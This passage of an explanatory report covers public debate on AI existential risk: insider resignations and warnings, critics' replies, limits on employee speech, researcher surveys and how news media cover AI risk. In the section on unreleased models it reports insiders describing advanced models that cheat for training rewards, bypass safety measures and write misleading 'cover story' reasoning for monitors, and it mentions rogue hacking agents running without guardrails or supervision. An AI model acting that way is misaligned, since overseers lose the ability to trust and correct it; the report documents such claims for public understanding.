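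| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | He had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly | He refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, and so risked shares he put at about 85% of his family's net worth | Mainly press coverage; no comparable view count |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Joint leadership of a team working on the control of superintelligence; he joined Anthropic the same month | 6.1 million views |
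| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril", from AI and from other crises | His job on the company's safeguards team; no known loss of shares | About 1 million views in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Both companies were "gambling with our lives" | His job and his unvested Anthropic shares; he kept equity in OpenAI | 169 million views in five days |

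Coxon's post drew about 28 times as many views as Leike's, although Leike held a much more senior position and complained about his own company's conduct. The view counts, from Lichtenberg and paddo, cover different periods, but the gap is far too large for that to explain. Sharma left during a week of several warnings from inside the industry, and Axios wrote at the time in *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) that the subject "hardly registers in the White House and Congress". Seven months later, Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Bernie Sanders, who is aligned with the Democrats, both responded to Coxon within about 48 hours.

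Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. That is true, but he still owns shares in OpenAI, so his sacrifice was real but limited. He could profit from those shares if warnings like his make AI companies look more valuable. If the warnings make them look less valuable, he would lose money on the shares in addition to what he gave up at Anthropic.

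### Why the thread spread so far

paddo attributes the thread's spread mainly to confirmation by serving staff. He argues that companies kept quiet when earlier researchers resigned, but this time Anthropic's own alignment lead, Hubinger, agreed within an hour and a half and gave a number. In his view, this made the resignation seem closer to a disclosure than to one person's grievance. The number of views on Hubinger's reply supports this explanation, but nobody has published hour-by-hour figures for the thread, and some colleagues may have replied because it was already spreading.

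The lost equity explains less of the thread's reach. Coxon disclosed it in an interview on Wednesday, and his first post already had more than 115 million views when Axios published the story. Kokotajlo had also risked far more of his own money than most people who resign, but he reached far fewer people. The lost equity may have prolonged the coverage, and it gave sympathetic reporters a reply to the charge of self-interest. For instance, Forlini (2026) criticised the thread in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* but praised Coxon for "putting his money where his mouth is".

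Forlini also suggests that the July 2026 break-ins had given the public a tangible example of AI going rogue. This would help explain why Coxon did better than Leike or Sharma, who spoke before the incidents. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because more than a thousand employees signed the July letter after the first incident, and by Lichtenberg's account it drew a weaker political response than one researcher's thread in September.

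Lichtenberg's own explanation starts with data centers, the buildings where companies train and run AI. When Hinton resigned in 2023, few people objected to them. Several polling organisations found that US opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, around the time of Sharma's resignation. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building them rapidly was a good thing. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter of 2026. On this account, Coxon was speaking to people who already distrusted the industry and were ready to believe the worst of it.

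The timing fits, but the two subjects are only loosely connected. Much of the opposition concerns higher electricity bills, which people can object to without believing that AI will kill anyone. Lichtenberg has no evidence that the people who shared the thread were opponents of data centers. A survey of those people could test the idea.

Lichtenberg also considers a less flattering mechanism, which the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and by repeating it they make it more plausible to others. Cascades can spread true claims as easily as false ones, and a small early push may be enough to start one. Sceptics saw such a push in the early publicity for Coxon's thread. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview with him 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts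 that cover AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. But paddo replies that giving a newspaper a story in advance is normal for anyone who leaves a job with a message to share.

All of these conditions were present in September 2026. The earlier cases differed from Coxon's in year, speaker, company and wording, among other things, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one difference. Chance may also have mattered, because X's recommendation algorithm can amplify small early differences. The record therefore supports saying that the thread spread after colleagues confirmed it, but not that their confirmation caused it to spread.

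### What the critics replied

Many critics objected that Coxon gave no details. Forlini complained that he named no project to shut down, no leader who should resign and no case in which managers had ignored a warning sign. She quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". She also quoted Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company because he had revealed nothing new about their practices. But Forlini saw one advantage in the vagueness, since other researchers might find it easier to speak up if nobody expected them to bring proof.

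Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, made the same complaint more formally. One standard way to analyse risk is the product

R = H × E × V

where H is the hazard, E is what the hazard might damage, and V is how vulnerable that thing is. The posts made E enormous, since it included every human life, but described H only as "AI", a word that covers many different systems. Benthall also asked what outcome could be "similarly bad" to extinction. The criticism is fair to the posts, but less so to the wider warning. Pachocki's essay, published two days earlier, identified a specific weakness in how OpenAI monitors its models.

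Others questioned Coxon's judgement. Osterhout (2026), in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, quotes a reply from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that anyone could reach so definite a conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Coxon told Axios he had been at Anthropic for four months, and Bremmer's remark also leaves out Coxon's time at OpenAI. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called the extinction claim "absolutely preposterous" and blamed the atmosphere inside the laboratories. If Hamiel is right, agreement among colleagues is weak evidence for the claim, because the same atmosphere has influenced them all.

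The computer scientist Cal Newport gave the most detailed answer. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, argues that the engineers were really talking about one kind of system. An AI agent, as he describes it, is an ordinary computer program that asks a language model what to do next, carries out the suggestion and repeats the process. Millions of programmers use such agents safely. The agents behind the summer's break-ins differed from these in four ways:

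- They had powerful tools and information for computer hacking.
- The underlying models had lost the guardrails that make them refuse dangerous requests.
- Few checks, or none, restricted the actions the agents could take.
- They ran for long periods, sometimes days, without human supervision.

Newport concludes that companies should stop making this kind of system more powerful, and he thinks they could do so with almost no loss of revenue. He expects such agents to cause serious harm, though he does not believe they can become superintelligent on their own. He suspects that the companies are motivated by a quasi-religious belief that superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it, rather than by commercial interests.

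Coxon describes people losing control of a technology that grows more powerful by the month, whereas Newport argues that companies are choosing to build one unsafe product and could choose otherwise. Despite their difference in tone, both men want developers to stop strengthening the systems they consider most dangerous. Newport gives no figures to support his claim about revenue. He also writes that Anthropic's engineers "declared that they have no interest in stopping", but neither reply he quotes contains such a declaration. According to Nolan, Marks explained in his thread that companies keep going because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

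### What limits insiders' speech

Confidentiality is one reason insiders stay vague. Technology companies routinely require employees to keep internal information secret, including the kind of emails and screenshots that Forlini asked for. But Coxon may have had little to reveal. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was worried it might cut corners later.

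Non-disparagement terms go further than confidentiality terms because they forbid criticism even when it reveals no secrets. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose their vested shares. The agreement also forbade signatories to mention that it existed. Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and the company soon released most former employees from the terms. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that it had used non-disparagement agreements too, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

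Equity can discourage people from speaking publicly even when no contract clause forbids it. Employees lose their unvested shares if they resign, and while they stay they have a financial reason not to alarm customers or investors. Shares in a private company are also hard to sell unless the company arranges a sale, so former employees may still depend on its goodwill.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them broke no law. They asked companies for four commitments:

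1. Do not use non-disparagement terms to suppress criticism about risks.
2. Give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation.
3. Support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

A California law in force since January 2026 protects employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It might not cover a pretraining researcher, and it does not give the same protection to a post on X. Hubinger and Marks spoke under their own names while still employed, but their chief executive largely agreed with them on this subject, so their example is weak evidence of how freely an employee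 could contradict him.

### Doubts about unreleased models

Anonymity allows employees to avoid some of these limits, but it makes their claims harder for readers to assess. In August 2026, an unnamed source told Axios that researchers had "a lot of real concern internally right now" (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Three months later, Axios published a much larger investigation, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, because the models had proved difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

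The sources said that more capable models are better at earning their training rewards by cheating, sometimes by bypassing safety measures. They also said that the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading "cover story" versions of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. There was also a debate about keeping future models for internal use only.

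An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

Two dozen sources are much better than one, but readers cannot tell how many work at each company, how senior they are or what share of the staff "many" refers to. Pachocki's essay supports part of the account on the record, since he had already written that OpenAI could rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning. The insiders contradict each other about executives. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, but Marks had written in September that the most senior people were the most worried.

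## Surveys of AI researchers and how their results are reported

Chief executives, famous scientists and employees who resign are a tiny part of a field in which tens of thousands of people publish research. Surveys reach some of the others, whose views rarely make the news.

### The 2023 AI Impacts survey

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the most quoted survey. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, found 18,459 working email addresses, and offered most people $50 to take part. The invitation did not mention risk. In all, 2,778 people (15%) responded.

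Each respondent saw one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions therefore covered existential risk, not only extinction. Every respondent also saw a fourth question, about how good or bad the long-run effects would be if machines could one day do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
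|---|---|---|---|
| General: will future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Control: will people's inability to control advanced AI cause it? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Hundred-year: will AI advances cause it within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Long-run effects: will they be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"? | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave a probability of 10% or more. About 68% thought good long-run outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

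AI Impacts had asked many of the same questions in 2022. Respondents then gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the survey a year later, that date was 2047, 13 years sooner, but the median answers on extinction or disempowerment had not changed.

### One set of answers, three headlines

Suppose ten researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 90%. The median, the midpoint of the answers in order, is 5%. The mean, the sum divided by the number of answers, is 14.4%. From the same data, one newspaper could correctly report that researchers put the risk at 5%, another that they put it at 14%, and a third that four in ten put it at 10% or more.

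The one answer of 90% causes most of the gap between the median and the mean. Without it, the mean falls to 6%, while the median stays at 5%. The share of researchers counted as worried also rises from 40% to 60% if a writer sets the threshold at 5% instead of 10%.

Which of these figures is right depends on the purpose. The median describes a typical respondent but would be the same if the most worried person had said 20% instead of 90%. The mean reflects how worried the minority is, but a few people can change it a lot.

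### Which figure people chose

In a March 2023 *New York Times* essay warning about AI, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote that the 2022 survey had covered over 700 researchers, and that half of them saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. The survey had 738 respondents, but the 10% figure came from a question about humans failing to control AI, which only 162 of them answered. The median answer to the general question about AI causing such an outcome was 5%.

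*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a text on AI safety, gives researchers' estimate as "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years", which leaves out disempowerment. The news site DailyAI reported that almost 58% of researchers believe there is a 5% chance of extinction or a similar outcome. In fact, these researchers gave a chance of *at least* 5%, and many of them gave a much higher one.

Scientific American's critical article, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, gave the median by reporting that half of respondents answered 5% or more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, is more informative because it gives both the median and the mean for the general question. In these few examples, the writers warning about AI chose higher figures than the critic did.

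### Surveys published in 2025 and 2026

A larger survey, by a team at University College London (UCL), did not ask for probabilities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. The team hand-sorted the 3,718 answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk, fewer than mentioned malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) or lost jobs (7.1%).

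Karanam, one of the researchers, wrote about this result for a general audience in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answered the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". The survey cannot support that answer, because it asked only for people's greatest worry. Someone can worry most about misinformation and still see a 10% chance of extinction. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents thought that AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, yet their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe was 5% or 10%. The UCL survey also put related fears in separate categories. Another 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control, and some answers about malicious use may have referred to catastrophic weapons.

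O'Donovan and colleagues summarise three other recent surveys, none of which produces a figure comparable with the 5% median:

- In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks.
- Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and classed 41% as ambivalent, because they saw both high risks and high benefits. Only 21% of the public fell into this group.
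- The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts. They were more optimistic than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation.

For a smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 experts, of whom about 10% replied. Of those who replied, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that gaining power helps with almost any goal. The experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Learning about AI safety may have made people worry, but people who were already worried also had more reason to read the arguments.

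Opinion on the pace of AI development may have shifted. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Some 35% chose slower progress, 38% chose faster and 27% chose the current speed. Tech Brew (2025) reported that in the UCL survey a year later, four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

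These results suggest growing support for a slowdown, which would fit the events of 2026, but they do not establish a trend because the surveys asked different groups different questions. Respondents can also agree that AI should not advance "as quickly as possible" without wanting it to stop. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, which would allow a direct comparison, but has so far described the results only as "coming soon".

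Expectations of what AI can do appear to have changed more clearly. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher who attended a safety event in October 2026, describes academics as still more cautious about speculation than others in the field, but reports that it has become very hard to find a concrete task they are sure AI will not manage soon. Some expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task before long, "but otherwise seem to live their lives as before". This is one person's impression, so it cannot show how common the attitude is.

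### Who did not answer

In the AI Impacts survey, 85% of the people with working addresses did not respond. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results would overstate the field's concern.

Katja Grace, who led the survey, answers this objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. About 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few people quit at the questions on extinction. Only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%.

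This is good evidence that AI safety enthusiasts did not produce the median. It is weaker evidence about people who did not respond, since they may differ from the respondents in other ways. Thomas Dietterich, a prominent sceptic and former AAAI president, told Scientific American that he declined to take part after reading the questions, because many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Grace replies that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before reading any mention of extinction.

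The UCL survey has the same problem to a greater degree. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%. Both figures are correct. The team invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey and 4,260 (4.3%) were included in the final analysis, which produced the 3.4% result.

### Unstable answers

In the AI Impacts results, the median estimate was 10% for an existential catastrophe caused by losing control of AI, but 5% for one caused by AI in any way. The first cannot be more likely than the second, which includes it. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the same gap appeared in 2022. Mentioning a specific cause probably makes a catastrophe easier to imagine.

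Answers about dates depended even more on how the question was framed. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better than people by 2047, but gave the same chance for every *occupation* only by 2116, although an occupation consists largely of tasks. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning.

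AI Impacts replies that nobody has repeated that experiment, and that a researcher who meant one in a million could have entered 0% or 1% rather than 5%. Respondents who had thought more about the subject also gave slightly higher answers. These points make an enormous error less likely, but the typical answer is still only a rough guide because it doubles when the wording changes.

Readers also cannot tell how much of the 5% refers to human extinction. AI Impacts says the share could be low, because some respondents wrote about other catastrophes in their comments. It warns that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead.

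### Are AI researchers good forecasters?

Building AI and predicting its effects on society are different skills. Grace and colleagues accept this and say that, as far as they know, their respondents have no unusual talent for forecasting. O'Donovan and colleagues go further, arguing that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides the uncertainty that is normal in science.

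Another reason for caution is that respondents disagreed widely on many questions. As Grace and colleagues point out, only a limited number of them can be close to the truth. The average of many rough guesses has been fairly accurate in other fields, but it may not be here.

AI Impacts defends the survey more modestly, arguing that governments have to act on some guess about the future and that informed guesses are better than unspoken ones. The results also disprove the claim that nobody who works on AI takes existential risk seriously. That conclusion requires only evidence that many researchers are worried, so it would hold even if every estimate were wrong.

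### Where the arguments part

Surveys of probabilities cannot explain why one researcher says 1% and another 90%. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) looks for the reasons in what people said on the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview programme, covering April 2018 to March 2026. The study first appeared in December 2025 and was revised in September 2026.

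The researchers worked in four steps:

1. Language models picked out each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises that supported them, including premises the guest had left unspoken. Two models did the work independently, and a third combined their results.
2. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal belief (how one thing leads to another), a definition or a value.
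3. They paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. This gave 9,182 pairs, of which 82% were incompatible.
4. Within each incompatible pair, they looked for the premises that clashed. They separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled a more basic one.

The researchers then compared the root disagreements with the mix of premises in the arguments. If people were equally likely to disagree about every kind of premise, the two columns below would match.

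| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from the mix of premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal belief | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The disagreement between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes that nobody can control superintelligence permanently, is typical. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people can recover from its failures. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that people can develop defences along the way, as they developed spam filters in response to spam. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and argues that people would have no chance to repair their defences after an existential catastrophe.

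Koçak and colleagues conclude that opponents seldom disagree about current facts. That is slightly too strong, because almost a fifth of the root disagreements are about facts, more than are about values. The overall pattern still matters for public debate because evidence and time can settle some disputes about causes and forecasts, whereas a dispute about values would need negotiation.

The study is a limited guide to the whole field because one host chose the guests, many of whom are not AI researchers. Most paired speakers never debated each other, and might have resolved some differences if they had. About three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one unspoken premise, which the models had to infer. Two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers. The authors note, however, that an earlier project also traced disagreement between opposing experts mainly to causes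 and forecasts, and that those experts hardly moved closer together after months of talks.

Forecasters are similarly divided. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts forecast that a deadly AI catastrophe is about five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress adds risk because it gives society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before a larger one killed 10% of the world's population.

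### Is there a consensus?

In 2023, 70% of the researchers surveyed thought that society should give AI safety research a higher priority, and 64% gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. But they disagreed about how likely an existential catastrophe is and how fast AI development should go. Only one in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more, so only a small minority share Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster. LeCun's near-certainty that the danger is negligible is not typical of the field either.

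The public often gets a less accurate picture of what researchers think. Lists of famous people's estimates make the extremes look like the main positions, although many researchers are somewhere in between and unsure. Reporting a mean as what "researchers estimate" makes the typical researcher sound more worried than they are. A headline that reports answers about people's greatest worry as a lack of concern makes researchers sound less worried than they are.

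In 2023, 55% of surveyed AI researchers said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher can hold that view and still put the existential risk at 5%, so a journalist could truthfully quote the same person as dismissing public fears or as sharing them.

In the 2023 survey, about half of the researchers who replied put the chance of human extinction or lasting disempowerment at 5% or less, while about four in ten put it at 10% or more. A fair summary would give both figures and the year, since the researchers replied before most of the progress and all of the incidents that now dominate the debate.

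## Studies of news coverage: which risks appear and who is quoted

People mostly hear about surveys of AI researchers and essays by company heads through the news, where journalists decide which risks to mention and whom to quote. Researchers measure those choices with content analysis, counting how often each risk or source appears in a large set of articles.

### How a content analysis works

Researchers who study news coverage first choose outlets, dates and a rule for which articles to include, and these choices affect the result. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) searched *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022 and kept the 208 articles that dealt with AI in the title or first paragraph. Nearly half came from the *Journal*, where 58% of the articles mainly stressed the benefits of AI, compared with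 29% at the *Post*. A sample with equal numbers from each paper would have looked less favourable to AI.

Researchers then write a coding scheme, a list of questions to answer about every article, with rules for doubtful cases. Vicsek and colleagues used 40 variables, such as which drawbacks of AI an article mentions and whether the people it cites have a stake in the product being discussed.

Several people then code the same articles separately, to check that they apply the scheme in the same way. The percentage of articles they agree on can mislead when a category is rare. Two coders who each labelled a random 4% of articles "existential risk" would still agree on about 92% of all the articles. Researchers therefore often use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when coders agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. The three graduate students who coded the 208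 articles generally scored above 0.80, which is high.

Newer studies use language models to code articles, because a model can process far more of them than a few students can. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o summarise and categorise every harm or risk that an article attributed to AI. To check its labels, two of the researchers categorised 1,060 of the summaries by hand, with an agreement score (alpha) of 0.97. GPT-4o found 36 of the 38 summaries about existential risk (95% recall), but a quarter of those it labelled existential belonged in other categories (75% precision), so its count is probably somewhat too high.

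The researchers' published instructions also mistakenly define "existential threats" as risks of unequal access to AI, the definition of a different category. If GPT-4o received the same text, it must have relied mainly on the category's name. The high recall suggests that this mostly worked, but the wrong definition may have caused some of the false alarms.

Two models can also give different results for the same article. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, asked GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for the moral of each news story, in a sentence and a few keywords. Human raters judged 96% of GPT-4o's keywords and 82% of Gemini's at least moderately relevant. But the models' lists of the most common keywords showed only low or moderate agreement, so Piper and Pearman combined the results.

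### How often existential risk appears

Allaham and colleagues made the broadest count, using English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The number of articles fell at each stage of their work.

| Stage | Articles |
|---|---|
| Found by searching for 41 terms related to AI | 1,218,058 |
| On recognised national news sites | 235,636 |
| On sites with a usable rating of political leaning | 163,314 |
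| Text available to download | 42,853 |
| Described an effect of AI, good or bad | 32,439 |
| Described at least one harm or risk | 16,312 |
| Mentioned existential risk | About 1,180 |

Existential risk appeared in 7.24% of the articles that described a harm, making it the fifth most common of six categories. Societal risks, such as job loss and political deception, appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy violations and discrimination, in 32.9%. Cognitive risks, such as over-reliance on AI, appeared in 14.2%, unsafe content in 8.3%, and environmental risks in 1.9%.

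The team reported only the six categories that GPT-4o recognised well. Existential risk ranked ninth among all twelve when individual harms were counted instead of articles, with 3.5% of the total. The category covered human extinction, the collapse of civilisation and loss of control. The team classed chatbots that explain how to build biological weapons as unsafe content, so the 7.24% figure does not include that part of the misuse argument.

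The share of articles on AI harms that mentioned existential risk varied by region and by the outlet's politics. It was 9.0% in Europe and the Middle East and 6.7% in North America. Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of these articles and left-wing outlets in 6.8%. In Australia and New Zealand, the share for right-wing outlets was 23.1%, but the sample included very few of them.

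The same team also compared six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a study for a conference on AI and ethics. The team sorted risks into seven categories from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology database, none of which is existential risk. They put stories about extinction under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", together with stories about unreliable chatbots. This category appeared in 20.0% of the US articles that reported a harm, and ranked fourth of the seven. Using that figure as a measure of existential risk would make the subject seem almost three times as common as the 27-country study suggests.

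Within the broad category, left-wing and right-wing US outlets also emphasized different risks. Left-wing outlets wrote about weak safeguards, for instance that ChatGPT "relies on crude guardrails that can be easily broken", while right-wing outlets concentrated on AI that might cause mass harm or wipe out humanity.

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, studied language about danger in general. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The share of articles with such language rose from 37.7% before the launch to 44.8% after it. They also hand-coded a random sample of 400 danger-related sentences. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the launch and two thirds of those from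 after it. In the rest, AI was often neutral or a protection against some other danger.

Much of that increase came from practical worries such as email fraud and cheating in exams. Broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, to almost 30% of the danger-related sentences, and some of these may have hinted at extinction. The data end on 31 May 2023, one day after the CAIS statement, so they include coverage of the March pause letter but almost none of the statement.

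Two more studies describe themes without measuring how often existential risk appears. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins examined 671 UK headlines about ChatGPT and AI from January to May 2023 and found that they alternated between promises of solving society's problems and warnings of "imminent and systemic dangers". João Magalhães and Rik Smit's *Less hype, more drama* covers *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. It reports that comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons or climate change were common in all three.

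| Study | Material | Share for existential risk | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles in three US newspapers, 2021–22 | "A few articles" | Not given |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 16,312 articles reporting AI harms, 2022–24 | 7.24% | Fifth of six |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | 12,385 articles reporting AI harms, 2022–24 | No separate figure; 20.0% in the US for a wider category | Wider category fourth of seven in the US |
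| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 articles on free news sites, 2022–23 | No separate figure; 44.8% for danger of any kind after ChatGPT | None |
| Roe and Perkins | 671 UK headlines, early 2023 | No comparable figure | None |
| Magalhães and Smit | Three newspapers in three countries, 2020–23 | Not measured | None |

The results look contradictory mainly because the researchers counted different things. News coverage often discussed AI's dangers after ChatGPT was released, but existential risk was a small part of that coverage. Comparisons with nuclear weapons can also recur in a newspaper for years, and readers can notice them, even if they appear in only a small share of its articles.

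The two studies by Allaham and colleagues stop in October 2024, nearly two years before the July 2026 break-ins and Coxon's resignation, so existential risk may well take up a larger share of the news now. The concern is older than any of this material. *Method, Mind, and Morality* summarises an analysis of 30 years of *New York Times* articles in which two researchers found growing concern about losing control of AI, alongside hope for its use in healthcare.

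### Who gets quoted

The best-known study of sources is *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 factsheet by Brennen and Nielsen for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. They examined eight months of AI reporting in six UK news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements, and 12% mentioned Elon Musk. Of the sources, 33% came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

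Brennen and others looked at which AI experts appeared in US and UK media over 30 years, in a study summarised by Ryazanov and colleagues. The ten most cited experts took up 70% of the space in both countries, and only 6% of the experts were women.

Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, studied *New York Times* articles on AI from January to March 2024. People working in commercial technology made up 67% of those quoted and 61% of those mentioned, while 3.5% of those mentioned came from civil society organisations. Barakat also noticed that reporters called company staff "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert", and that they usually cast outsiders as sceptics. Her study covers only one newspaper over three months, and she does not say how many articles she sampled. She writes for a firm that campaigns on the politics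 of technology. Her interpretation of the quotations depends more on judgement than her counts do.

Vicsek and colleagues compared each article's tone with the kinds of people it cited. Among articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product, 71% were mainly positive. The figure was 46% for articles that also cited people without a stake, and 12% for those that cited nobody with a stake. University researchers counted as having a stake if they were developing the product.

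This pattern does not prove that company sources make reporters more positive, because a story's subject can affect both its tone and whom it quotes. A story about a product launch, for example, is likely to be cheerful and to quote the manufacturer. Reporters can also raise criticisms themselves. Of the *New York Times* articles that cited only people with a stake, 38% still stressed the costs of AI, compared with 7% at *The Wall Street Journal*.

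### The denominator problem

Suppose ten articles each quote one executive and two outsiders. Industry then supplies 33% of the sources but appears in 100% of the articles. A critic who says that every article quotes an executive would be right, as would an editor who replies that outsiders outnumber executives two to one.

The Reuters Institute's 33% figure has been reported in two ways. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* says that 33% of the unique sources came from industry, but the Institute's announcement of the study, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, says that 33% of articles were based on industry sources. The factsheet's summary supports Nielsen's version, since it says that a plurality of sources came from industry. If "unique" means that each person counts only once, an executive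 quoted in fifty articles adds no more to the total than a professor quoted in one.

In the data from Vicsek and colleagues, how prominent industry looks depends heavily on how appearances are counted. Someone from a company appeared in 155 of their 208 articles, or 75%. Independent experts appeared in 134, politicians and officials in 35, former company employees in 32, and activists in 8. Counting each group once per article gives 364 appearances, of which company voices make up 43%. The same articles could therefore be reported as showing that industry appears in three quarters of AI news or that most voices come from outside industry.

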